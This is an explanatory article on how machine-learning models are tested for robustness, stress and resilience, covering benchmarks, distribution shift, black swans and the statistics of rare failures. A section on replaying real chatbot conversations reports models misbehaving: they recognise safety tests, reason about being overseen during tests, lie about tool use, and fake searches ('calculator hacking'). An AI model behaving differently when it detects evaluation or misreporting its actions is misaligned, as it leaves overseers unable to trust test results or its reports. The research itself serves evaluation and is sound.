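# Stress testing and robustness: how machine-learning models are tested on rare, unseen and catastrophic inputs

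## What robustness, stress testing and resilience mean

Robustness tests and stress tests show how a machine-learning system behaves when its inputs differ from the ones its makers prepared it for. Robustness is how well performance holds up, on average, under everyday variation and moderate change, such as a blurred photograph or a different hospital's scanner. A stress test uses inputs chosen because they are extreme or unusual, or because mistakes on them would have serious consequences. Resilience is the ability of the whole system around the model to limit the damage from a shock that the designers did not plan for, and to recover.

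A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers collect examples with correct answers, such as labelled photographs, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs mostly match the correct answers. These examples are the training data. A model could match them by memorising them, which would be useless on a new photograph, so engineers score the finished model on examples they kept out of training, called held-out test data. A phrase like "99% accurate" usually refers to the score on this test data.

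A distribution describes which inputs a model receives and how often each kind occurs. For a car's camera in Arizona, sunny scenes are common and snowy ones are rare. Loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is. In the simplest scheme, a right answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 1, so the average loss is the error rate. A weather forecaster might instead measure loss in degrees, and an insurer might measure it in money. The tail of a distribution is its rare end, where the most extreme inputs or losses lie.

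### What the average hides

Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its right answer, $\ell(f(x),y)$ for the loss, and $P$ for the distribution. The average loss over $P$ is

$$L_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,\ell(f(x),y)\,],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over inputs that turn up as often as $P$ dictates. Nobody possesses all of $P$, so testers estimate this figure from $n$ held-out examples by adding up their losses and dividing by $n$. *Robustness and Generalization* (2010), a theoretical paper on when learning carries over to new data, writes the average loss on test samples in just this way. The estimate is a fair one as long as the examples are a random draw from $P$ and the model goes on meeting $P$ once it is in use.

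*Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) argues that held-out testing guards against memorisation but treats all examples as equal and all failures as equal. When every example has equal weight, the score depends mostly on common inputs. If people appear in only a few of the test photographs, mistakes about people barely change it. The score also leaves out context. A tester who counts how many stop signs a model finds does not record whether a cyclist or a pedestrian was in the same picture. Mistaking a person for an animal counts as one error, the same as mistaking a cat for a dog, and misreading a pedestrian counts the same as misreading a can in the road. A system with 99% accuracy can therefore have severe faults in the remaining 1%.

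A made-up case with 10,000 test inputs shows how far accuracy and damage can come apart.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 150 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 98.5% |
| Cost of the errors | 99 at 1 unit, one at 5,000 | 150 at 1 unit |
| Total damage | 5,099 | 150 |
| Damage per input | 0.51 | 0.015 |

Model A is more accurate but does about 34 times the damage. The exact figure of 5,000 hardly matters, because A is the worse model whenever its one bad error does more than 51 units of damage. If the test set had not included the input that caused this error, A would have looked better on both accuracy and damage.

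Weighting errors by seriousness requires someone to judge how serious each one is, which is one reason testers have mostly just counted errors. Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out that plain counts save the labour of sorting mistakes by kind and context. The seriousness of an error also depends on what the system is for. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares a filter that picks out videos safe for children with a system that spots shoplifters. For the filter, letting one harmful video through is worse than blocking several harmless ones, while a shopkeeper may accept false alarms in order to miss few thieves.

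Testing used to be less purely statistical. In 1986 Giovanni Guida and Giancarlo Mauri proposed testing language software on a random sample of text and a separate set of sentences that said the same thing in different ways. Rostamzadeh and colleagues think testing later narrowed as a side effect of the success of statistical methods in the 1990s.

### Robustness as an average after a shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in a model's training data and those it receives in use. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) describes robustness as a trained model's ability to keep its predictions reliable when its inputs change in specified ways. Some of these changes are adversarial, meaning that an attacker designs them to mislead the model. Others occur without an attacker, such as sensor noise, bad weather, image compression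 and gradual changes in the world since the data was collected.

To turn this into a number, a tester fixes a set $U(P)$ of shifted distributions near $P$, works out the average loss under each of them, and reports the largest:

$$\max_{Q\in U(P)}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\,\ell(f(x),y)\,].$$

Suppose a model gets 2% of clear photographs wrong, 5% of rainy ones and 11% of foggy ones, and the set consists of those three conditions. Its worst-case average loss is 11%, even if rain and fog are so rare that its average error over a whole year is close to 2%.

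A robustness score depends on which distributions count as "near" $P$. One common choice lets $Q$ give each input up to $k$ times the weight it has under $P$. With $k=2$, the worst permitted shift doubles the error rates of the two models above, to 2% for A and 3% for the other, so A still looks safer. Measuring damage instead of errors correctly ranks A as more dangerous, at 1.02 units per input against 0.03, but only because the tester knew how much damage each error would do and already had the disastrous input. An input with zero weight under $P$ still has zero weight after any multiplication, so this kind of shift never introduces new inputs. Other choices allow small changes to the inputs themselves, such as blurring a picture or adding fog. These changes produce new inputs, but only ones that resemble the old. An input of a kind absent, or almost absent, from the training data is called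 out-of-distribution, and a robustness score covers such inputs only to the extent that the chosen set includes them.

### Stress tests and where they come from

In a stress test the scenario need not be anywhere near ordinary experience. The tester names a scenario $s$, for instance a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across an unlit road in heavy rain, and collects or builds inputs that belong to it. With $P_s$ for the distribution of inputs inside the scenario, and $w$ for the severity of a given mistake in a given situation, the scenario loss is

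$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_s}\,[\,w(x,y,f(x))\;\ell(f(x),y)\,].$$

This formula does not include the scenario's frequency. It can therefore be used when the frequency is unknown, as it often is, but scenario loss alone does not measure risk. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, as Tamponi and colleagues note, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A stress test can measure the severity of harm in the scenario, but the probability must be estimated separately.

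Engineers strain building materials to see how they behave, and doctors put heart patients on treadmills while monitoring their pulse and blood pressure. Banks began stress testing in the early 1990s. *Stress testing of banks* (Dent, Westwood and Segoviano, 2016) describes how trading desks first estimated the effect of past crises on their current holdings. One was the crash of 1987, when major stock markets lost between 19% and 40% in a month. Because past crises tend not to repeat, banks added hypothetical scenarios that were "severe but plausible". From 1996, international rules required any bank that wanted to use its own models of market risk to run bank-wide tests. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank began testing whole national banking systems in 1999.

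The scenarios that banks used before the global financial crisis were far milder than the crisis itself, and the losses they had estimated fell well short of the real ones. The word "plausible" was probably partly to blame, since risk committees tend to find a scenario plausible when it resembles something they have already lived through. Regulators responded with harsher tests. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tested the largest American banks in early 2009 and published the results for each bank.

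The Federal Reserve still runs such a test every year. In June 2026 it tested 32 large banks against an imaginary global recession in which unemployment peaked at 10%, house prices fell by 30% and commercial property lost 39% of its value (Federal Reserve, 2026). The banks' projected losses came to about $708 billion, including roughly $200 billion on credit cards, and every bank stayed above its minimum capital requirement.

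### Resilience as a path over time

A total loss doesn't show what happens afterwards. The Federal Reserve's fuller account of its 2026 test tracks the banks' capital ratio, which compares the funds they have for absorbing losses with their risk-weighted assets. The ratio falls from 12.8% to 11.2%, then rises to 12.7% by the end of the scenario. Resilience concerns both the fall and the recovery. *Resilience* (2026), the text of a keynote lecture, states that resilience requires both the capacity to withstand a shock and the ability to recover from it, and gives Humpty Dumpty as an example of an object with neither. *Contested logistics* (2025), which applies the idea to transport networks, defines resilience as absorbing shocks and recovering quickly, and notes that managers who aim for it assume that systems will fail sooner or later.

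One way to put a number on resilience is to add up the performance lost between the shock and the recovery. If $q(t)$ is performance at time $t$, $q_0$ its level before a shock at time $t_0$, and $t_1$ the moment when it returns to that level, the lost performance is

$$\int_{t_0}^{t_1}\bigl(q_0-q(t)\bigr)\,dt.$$

A service that loses 40% of its capacity for one hour loses 0.4 hours' worth of work. One that loses only 5% for a day loses 1.2 hours' worth, three times as much. This total can mislead when a system can't recover after falling below a certain level, as with a bank that runs out of capital, so the depth of the fall has to be examined separately.

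A model by itself seldom has much resilience. If a classifier misreads a sign and is not updated, it will misread the same sign again. Recovery comes from outside the model: a second sensor, a human driver, a team that retrains the model, or a fallback, which is the safer action a system takes when it judges that it cannot handle an input. *Resilient-native and Intelligent NextG Systems* (2025), a paper on future wireless networks, distinguishes robustness from resilience by when the work happens. Robust designs do their work offline, in advance, while resilient ones adapt during the event and assume that unforeseen events will happen. Fault tolerance is an older and narrower idea. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026) describes a fault-tolerant computer system as one that keeps running through the kinds of failure its designers already know about, for example by keeping spare copies of its data.

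### Black swans and gray swans

An unforeseen disaster is usually called a black swan, after Nassim Nicholas Taleb's 2007 book *The Black Swan*. In the prologue, Taleb gives a black swan three attributes: nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, its impact is extreme, and people afterwards concoct explanations that make it look predictable. Whether an event qualifies depends on the observer. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators. Taleb considers the search for an "objective" black swan the worst misreading of the idea.

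Taleb's *Glossary*, from the same book, also defines a gray swan as an event, such as an earthquake or a market crash, that people can partly take into account but can't calculate precisely. *Grey swan tropical cyclones* (Lin and Emanuel, 2015) gave the term a sense that is more useful for testing. Its gray swan is a high-impact storm that nobody would predict from history alone but that people may be able to foresee by combining physical knowledge with historical data. No one has ever observed a tropical cyclone in the Persian Gulf. Lin and Emanuel generated 3,100 artificial storms affecting Dubai from the region's actual climate, and the worst raised the sea there by more than 7 metres. They estimated the chance of a surge of about 4 metres at roughly 1 in 10,000 per year. They don't count Hurricane Katrina as a gray swan, because several studies had anticipated what such a storm would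 do to New Orleans.

Lin and Emanuel insist that predicting a gray swan is useful only if the prediction includes a probability, but Taleb thought people could not estimate such probabilities precisely. Lin and Emanuel's own checks partly support him. They estimated that a storm surge like the one in Tampa, Florida, in 1921 would recur every 100 to 300 years, but when they changed their assumption about storm sizes, the estimate fell to as little as 60 years.

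A scenario that a tester can write down is no longer a black swan, so a set of tests written in advance contains none, however unusual the tests are. A perfect score on those tests is therefore no direct evidence about events that nobody listed. Treating it as such evidence is an example of the round-trip fallacy, which Taleb's *Glossary* defines as confusing no evidence of black swans with evidence that there are none.

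Taleb also argues that people prevent the disasters they foresee, so the September 11 attacks would not have happened if the risk had been reasonably conceivable the day before. Hurricane Katrina is a clear counterexample, because people foresaw that a hurricane could flood New Orleans but did not strengthen the levees enough to prevent it. Listing an event makes it possible to test a system against it, but someone still has to fix the weaknesses.

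Tests can cover unforeseen events only indirectly. Taleb pointed out that whether an event is a surprise depends on the observer, so testers can make a familiar event new to a model by removing every example of it from the training data. They can also test general habits, such as noticing that an input is unfamiliar and handing over control, which should help whatever the surprise is. Reverse stress tests, which start from a disaster and search for inputs that would cause it, can reveal scenarios that nobody had thought of. All these methods assume that real surprises will resemble the test cases, and none of them measures what Taleb later called antifragility, the capacity to gain from shocks.

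*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) includes "Black Swan and Tail Risk Robustness" in its research agenda for AI safety. One of its examples is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements, set off a feedback loop and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. Another is the stop sign, which a car may meet half hidden, on a shirt, on the side of a bus, or held upside down by a traffic officer who does not want anyone to stop. These are gray swans at most, because they have already been identified. The paper proposes benchmarks that stress-test systems to find their breaking points, using simulated events where real ones are lacking and drastic shifts rather than mild ones.

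In *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) propose a competing definition, under which black swans can occur even in a stationary world, one whose rules and probabilities stay fixed, because people misjudge both how likely an event is and how bad it would be. They argue that designers of algorithms wrongly assume that black swans come only from a changing environment. Let $R$ be the true reward, a negative number for a loss, and $u(R)$ the reward as people perceive it. An event is an "S-black swan" if $R-u(R)<-C$ for some large $C$, so that the true loss is far worse than the perceived one, and if people treat it as impossible although its real probability lies between zero and some small $\varepsilon$. Lee and colleagues prove that longer experience drives ordinary estimation error to zero but leaves a gap to the truth, because people are estimating the world as they misperceive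 it.

Lee and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their mathematics. Their leading example is the bank Lehman Brothers, which collapsed in 2008. They argue that only investors' perception changed in the 72 hours before it failed, but investors who pull their money out of a bank also change its situation. Another example is a customer who pays 15 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000. The expected loss is only 10, so the customer is taking a rare loss too seriously, not too lightly. The definition does identify a class of events that testers can do something about. In a stationary world, a rare event keeps its probability and a long enough record will eventually contain it, but an event that becomes possible only after the world has changed may not appear in any record.

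### One word for all of it

Many authors use "robustness" for everything above. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a literature survey, found that the notion is ill-defined and that different branches of machine learning approach it differently. In statistics, a robust method is one that copes with outliers or wrong assumptions about the shape of the data. *Robustness and Generalization* applies the word to the learning procedure, and its main theorem is that a procedure generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust". Tamponi and colleagues found that computer vision researchers use it for accuracy on held-out data, accuracy on corrupted images and resistance to attack. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023), a doctoral thesis, says it uses the term loosely, "to evoke sturdiness".

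"Resilience" is also used inconsistently. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025) defines robustness in terms of anticipated uncertainties, and resilience in terms of unforeseen events and recovery, much as control engineers do. It reports that epidemiologists often say "robustness" where they mean resilience, and that engineers in some branches do the reverse. The keynote *Resilience* treats robustness as one of resilience's two components, alongside adaptivity.

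The confusion has legal consequences, because the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust without defining robustness. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) interprets the relevant article as covering reliable operation, resistance to manipulation, fallback and safe recovery from failure, and puts stress testing under the same heading. Tamponi and colleagues discuss an even broader technical standard, which describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, something no test could establish. They propose that anyone who claims robustness should state what has to stay stable and which changes it has to withstand. They consider "robust to dissimilar inputs" too vague, because a model may perform well on a new distribution within its own field but fail entirely on inputs from an unrelated field.

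## Measuring robustness to everyday variation and moderate shifts

The easiest way to obtain shifted inputs is to degrade the ones already in the test set, because their correct answers stay the same. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, did this to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Their test, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions at five strengths each, producing 75 altered copies of the test set. The corruptions include sensor noise, several kinds of blur, snow, fog and heavy JPEG compression. They discourage training on these corruptions because earlier studies had found that training a network on one kind of blur does not make it robust to other kinds.

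Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that network $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at strength $s$. The corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

Dividing by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012, stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the result. Suppose a network gets 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of images wrong at the five strengths of fog, while AlexNet gets 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% wrong. The sums are 200 and 300, so the network's corruption error for fog is 200/300, or 67%. The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 corruptions, and lower is better.

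AlexNet's mean corruption error is 100 by construction. ResNet-50, a much better network from 2015, scored 76.7, only 23% lower, although its error rate on clean photographs was 45% lower (23.9% against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich also subtracted each network's clean error, to count only the additional mistakes that the corruption caused. On that measure networks had barely improved since AlexNet, and had perhaps become slightly worse, so the newer networks' gains on corrupted pictures, such as foggy ones, came mostly from their better accuracy on pictures in general.

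The single figure also hides wide variation between corruptions. ResNet-50, for example, scored 57 on changed brightness and 89 on frosted-glass blur. All 15 corruptions count equally, regardless of how often a real camera would encounter them, so the score is not the model's error rate on images from any camera in use.

### New hospitals, cameras and regions

When a hospital buys a new scanner, many properties of its images change together. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that arise in real use, rather than shifts created with image filters. In some, the test data comes from places or people absent from the training data. In others, the training and test data contain the same groups, and the model is scored on the group where it performs worst.

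| Task | Shift | Measure | Ordinary score | Shifted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Naming animals in wildlife photographs | New cameras | F1, averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | Accuracy | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Counting heads of wheat | New fields | Accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% |
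| Spotting toxic comments | Worst demographic group | Accuracy | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Completing computer code | New code collections | Accuracy on key terms | 75.4% | 67.9% |

(F1 is a score that penalises both missed animals and false identifications.)

Drops like these can occur because the new inputs are unfamiliar or because they are harder. Wheat heads, for example, are difficult to pick out in a dense field, whatever the model was trained on. To separate the two causes, Koh and colleagues trained a second wheat model on a mixture that included the new fields and scored both models on the same pictures. Because the pictures were equally hard for both models, the gap of 13.7 points is due to unfamiliarity. The hospital figures lack this control, so part of that gap might reflect harder slides.

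The table shows how large drops can be but not their typical size, because Koh and colleagues looked for shifts that hurt performance and left out those that did not, including one in object recognition for driving in different locations. They also tried three training methods designed to help models cope with shifts. None helped much on most of the datasets, and some made performance worse. The clearest success was on toxic comments, where a method that concentrates on the group on which the model is least accurate raised accuracy for that group from 56% to 70%, still far below the overall average of 92.2%.

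Researchers still use both kinds of test. For example, *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), a study of whether a model's confidence scores stay accurate after a shift, uses corrupted images and three of the WILDS datasets.

### Harmless rewording

For text, a tester can change the wording and check whether the model's answer stays the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a method called CheckList, which borrows from software engineering. The user lists the abilities a task needs, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three types of test for each. A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple sentences with known answers, often made by filling in a template. An invariance test alters something irrelevant, such as a place name, and counts how often the output changes.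 A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to a message should not make the model rate it as more positive. Testers can run invariance and directional tests on unlabelled text because these tests don't require known correct answers.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList on sentiment analysis, judging whether a text is positive or negative. They tested products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon and two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, which had scored 92.7% and 94.8% on an ordinary test. Replacing one neutral word with another changed between 9% and 16% of the predictions, and switching place names changed between 6% and 21%. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", each of the three products failed at least 90% of the time, compared with 7% for RoBERTa. In a separate trial, people who used CheckList found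 almost three times as many bugs as people who did not.

The products date from 2019, so these rates don't show how language models perform in 2026. A model that labels every sentence neutral would pass every invariance test, so passing shows that a model is consistent but not that it is correct. A 90% failure rate on one template applies only to sentences the tester generated, which may be rare in real messages.

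### Accuracy on the line

Scores fell with all three methods when conditions changed, but the drops are often predictable, which is the best argument for trusting ordinary scores. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its ordinary accuracy. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. $R^2$, which is 1 when a line accounts for all the variation, was 0.996 for ImageNet models tested on a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test, 0.990 for small pictures with added fog, and 0.984 for the satellite images in WILDS. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of ordinary training data changed both accuracies but kept the model on the same line.

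The line is straight only after a transformation that stretches the scale near 100%, where going from 98% to 99% halves the errors. This is the probit transformation $\Phi^{-1}$, in which $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why a line appears. Two classes of input, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, form round clouds in $d$ dimensions, with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. A classifier splits them with a flat boundary at right angles to a direction $\theta$ of length 1, and its accuracy is $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$. The shift then moves the centre to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and changes the spread to $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these values gives

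$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ordinary accuracy})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta.$$

The term with $\alpha/\gamma$ gives a line that all the classifiers share. The term with $\theta\cdot\Delta$ differs between classifiers, but it is typically only about $1/\sqrt d$, because in many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. With 100,000 dimensions that is about 0.003, which hardly matters. If $\alpha/\gamma=0.7$, a model with 90% accuracy before the shift has about 81.5% after it, and one with 99% has about 94.8%.

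The argument depends on the shift being independent of the model. Someone who studies the classifier can choose $\Delta$ to point directly against $\theta$, which makes the last term about 300 times its typical size and can push the model far below the line. A stress tester who searches for a model's weaknesses does much the same thing. The line is therefore evidence about naturally occurring shifts, but much weaker evidence about inputs that someone selected because the model fails on them.

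### Effective robustness

If a model's shifted accuracy mostly follows from its ordinary accuracy, a high shifted score alone does not show that a training method made the model robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore measure the distance above the line, which they call effective robustness:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-b\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\bigr).$$

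Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is ordinary accuracy, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted data, and $b$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. If the line predicts 68% and 77%, their effective robustness is $+7$ and $-1$ points, although the second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted data.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that most techniques for improving robustness did not improve it on natural shifts. Success on artificial corruptions was at best a weak predictor of success on natural shifts, which seriously limits what ImageNet-C can show. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but even the best of these models gained only one or two points on newly collected photographs, and a model trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

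A positive $\rho$ can also mislead, because a model can have one and still be less accurate on the shifted test than it would be with standard training. Networks trained to resist attackers had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test with neighbouring video frames. Yet the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the same network without that training. Their ordinary accuracy had fallen so far that the line predicted even lower accuracy on the shifted test.

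The linear relationship fails in several cases. Among models with 95% ordinary accuracy on the tissue slides, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from 95% down to about 50%, which is no better than chance. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the scatter. When plain random noise was added to small pictures, the linear fit had an $R^2$ of only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues followed their theory and gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the pictures, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. The relationship is also not linear on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that Hendrycks and others chose because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored near chance on it, while accuracy rose steeply among stronger models.

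Models with higher ordinary accuracy can even do worse after a shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can happen when the training data is noisy and the inputs contain many irrelevant features.

So an ordinary test score is a good basis for ranking models under the kinds of shift for which the line holds. Researchers still have to collect shifted data and test a range of models on it to find out whether the line holds.

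### Models that tie and then come apart

The line also can't distinguish between models with the same ordinary score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that training often leaves important behaviour undetermined, because many different models fit the data equally well. In one of their examples, a standard model of an epidemic, early cases grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is now the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early data is enough to estimate this difference, but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. Cases grow by about 10% a day both with $\beta=1.1$ and $D=1$ and with $\beta=0.15$ and $D=20$, but the epidemic peaks with 0.4% of the population infected at once in the first case and 30% in the second.

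To look for the same problem in image recognition, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices during training. They compared the spread of the copies' scores on the ordinary test with the spread on stress tests, including the strongest corruptions in ImageNet-C. They repeated the experiment with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on 300 million images.

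| Test | ResNet-50: mean (standard deviation) | BiT: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

(ObjectNet consists of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions.)

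The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on the ordinary test. A copy one standard deviation above the average would classify 22.1% of the pixelated images correctly, and a copy one standard deviation below would classify 17.3% correctly. Small differences in accuracy on the ordinary test did not predict which copies would do well on the corrupted images. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 16% of ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet images.

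The medical evidence supports the same conclusion but is more limited. Ten copies of a model for diagnosing eye disease varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera, a result based on 287 images. Ten copies of a skin-disease model seemed to differ systematically on one skin type, though chance could explain most of the variation on the others.

With language the differences were large. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT five times from scratch and then adapted each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models agreed well with human judges, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The team then checked whether the models rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman, and did the same for other jobs. The correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some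 models relied on gender stereotypes far more than others, a difference that the ordinary test did not reveal. (Reliance on such shortcuts, patterns that work only until conditions change, is a wider problem.)

These results are compatible with accuracy on the line. Miller and colleagues compared models whose ordinary accuracies differed widely, which makes a scatter of two or three points look small. D'Amour and colleagues compared models within a fraction of a point of each other. The line predicts almost no difference between such models, so it is little help in choosing among them, though it can still separate a good model from a poor one.

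How much the seed matters also depends on the shift. It mattered little when brightness changed. In WILDS, Koh and colleagues found that results from repeated training runs varied only slightly more on shifted data than on ordinary data, with average standard deviations of 2.6 and 2.0 points. They suggest the variation may have stayed small because the models were trained on data from several places and the final model was chosen by its performance on separate shifted data.

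### Replaying real conversations

Chatbot developers can test more directly, because they have records of what users ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses these records to forecast how an unreleased model will behave. The team takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about using a tool. The team uses the share of bad replies as its forecast. After the release, it runs the same checks on real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was.

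The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models of the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. It compared the method, Deployment Simulation, with OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts tests, a set of real requests that had provoked misbehaviour before. Those tests cover only nine kinds of forbidden content, such as hate and extremism. When the rate of one of these nine changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, and Challenging Prompts 54%. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of changes of that size 84% of the time.

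The figures of 92% for the replay method and 54% for Challenging Prompts are 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. Nine of the 13 concerned earlier models, which the team studied in retrospect. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were about extremist content, where the tests had recorded no failures by either model and so predicted no change. On the other ten comparisons, the replay method was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven. When Williams and colleagues included small changes as well, the replay method was right 20 times out of 27 and Challenging Prompts 16. The replay method is probably better, but by less than the percentages suggest.

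The simulation did not clearly beat an even simpler forecast, that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score over all 20 was no better. It did much better than the simpler forecast on lying about tools, predicting 198 cases per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 207, up from 65 for the previous model. Its worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

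In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues report that a typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Most of the largest errors arose because the replay did not fully reproduce the real product. They estimate that with a perfect replay, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Replay also avoids a problem that undermines many safety tests, which is that models can recognise them. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own work came from tests or real use. The model labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It often identified the tests from exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

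A model that can spot a test when asked does not necessarily behave differently in one. But in tests of honesty and rule-following, GPT-5.2 also reasoned unprompted about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its test score will underestimate its failures in use. Test detection probably does not explain the weak forecasts from Challenging Prompts, since those prompts came from real users.

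### The rarest failure a replay can show

If a failure occurs with probability $p$ per conversation, a random sample of $N$ conversations contains it at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N\approx 1-e^{-Np}.$$

OpenAI puts the method's limit at 1 in 200,000 messages. The study used about 200,000 conversations from each of the three earlier models. In a sample of that size, a failure with a rate of 1 in 200,000 appears once on average and has a 37% chance of not appearing at all. In all 1.3 million conversations, a failure with a rate of 1 in 1.3 million would appear once on average.

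A single bad reply among a million is also easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues assume that their automated search is certain to notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it turns up at least ten times. For the 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, they calculate that this requires a rate of about 1 in 35,000. At that rate the sample would contain 20 cases on average, and the chance of fewer than ten is about 0.5%. Known kinds of misbehaviour are easier to find, because the team has a specific check for each. (What a sample with no failures can rule out is a separate calculation.)

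A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only a 12% chance of appearing in the 1.3 million replayed conversations. A service that handled 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily. Replaying more conversations could reveal rarer failures, but only in situations that users of the old model had already been in. If the new model can operate a tool that the old one lacked, the old records contain no examples of its use.

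## How many tests it takes to rule out a rare failure

A test run without a single failure still leaves room for a failure rate above zero, and a short calculation shows how much room. Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each use and passes $n$ independent tests, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances on another. The probability of passing them all is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5% and solve for $p$:

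$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system passes all $n$ tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 3 in 10,000. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would pass every test less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A single failure raises the 95% limit to about $4.7/n$.

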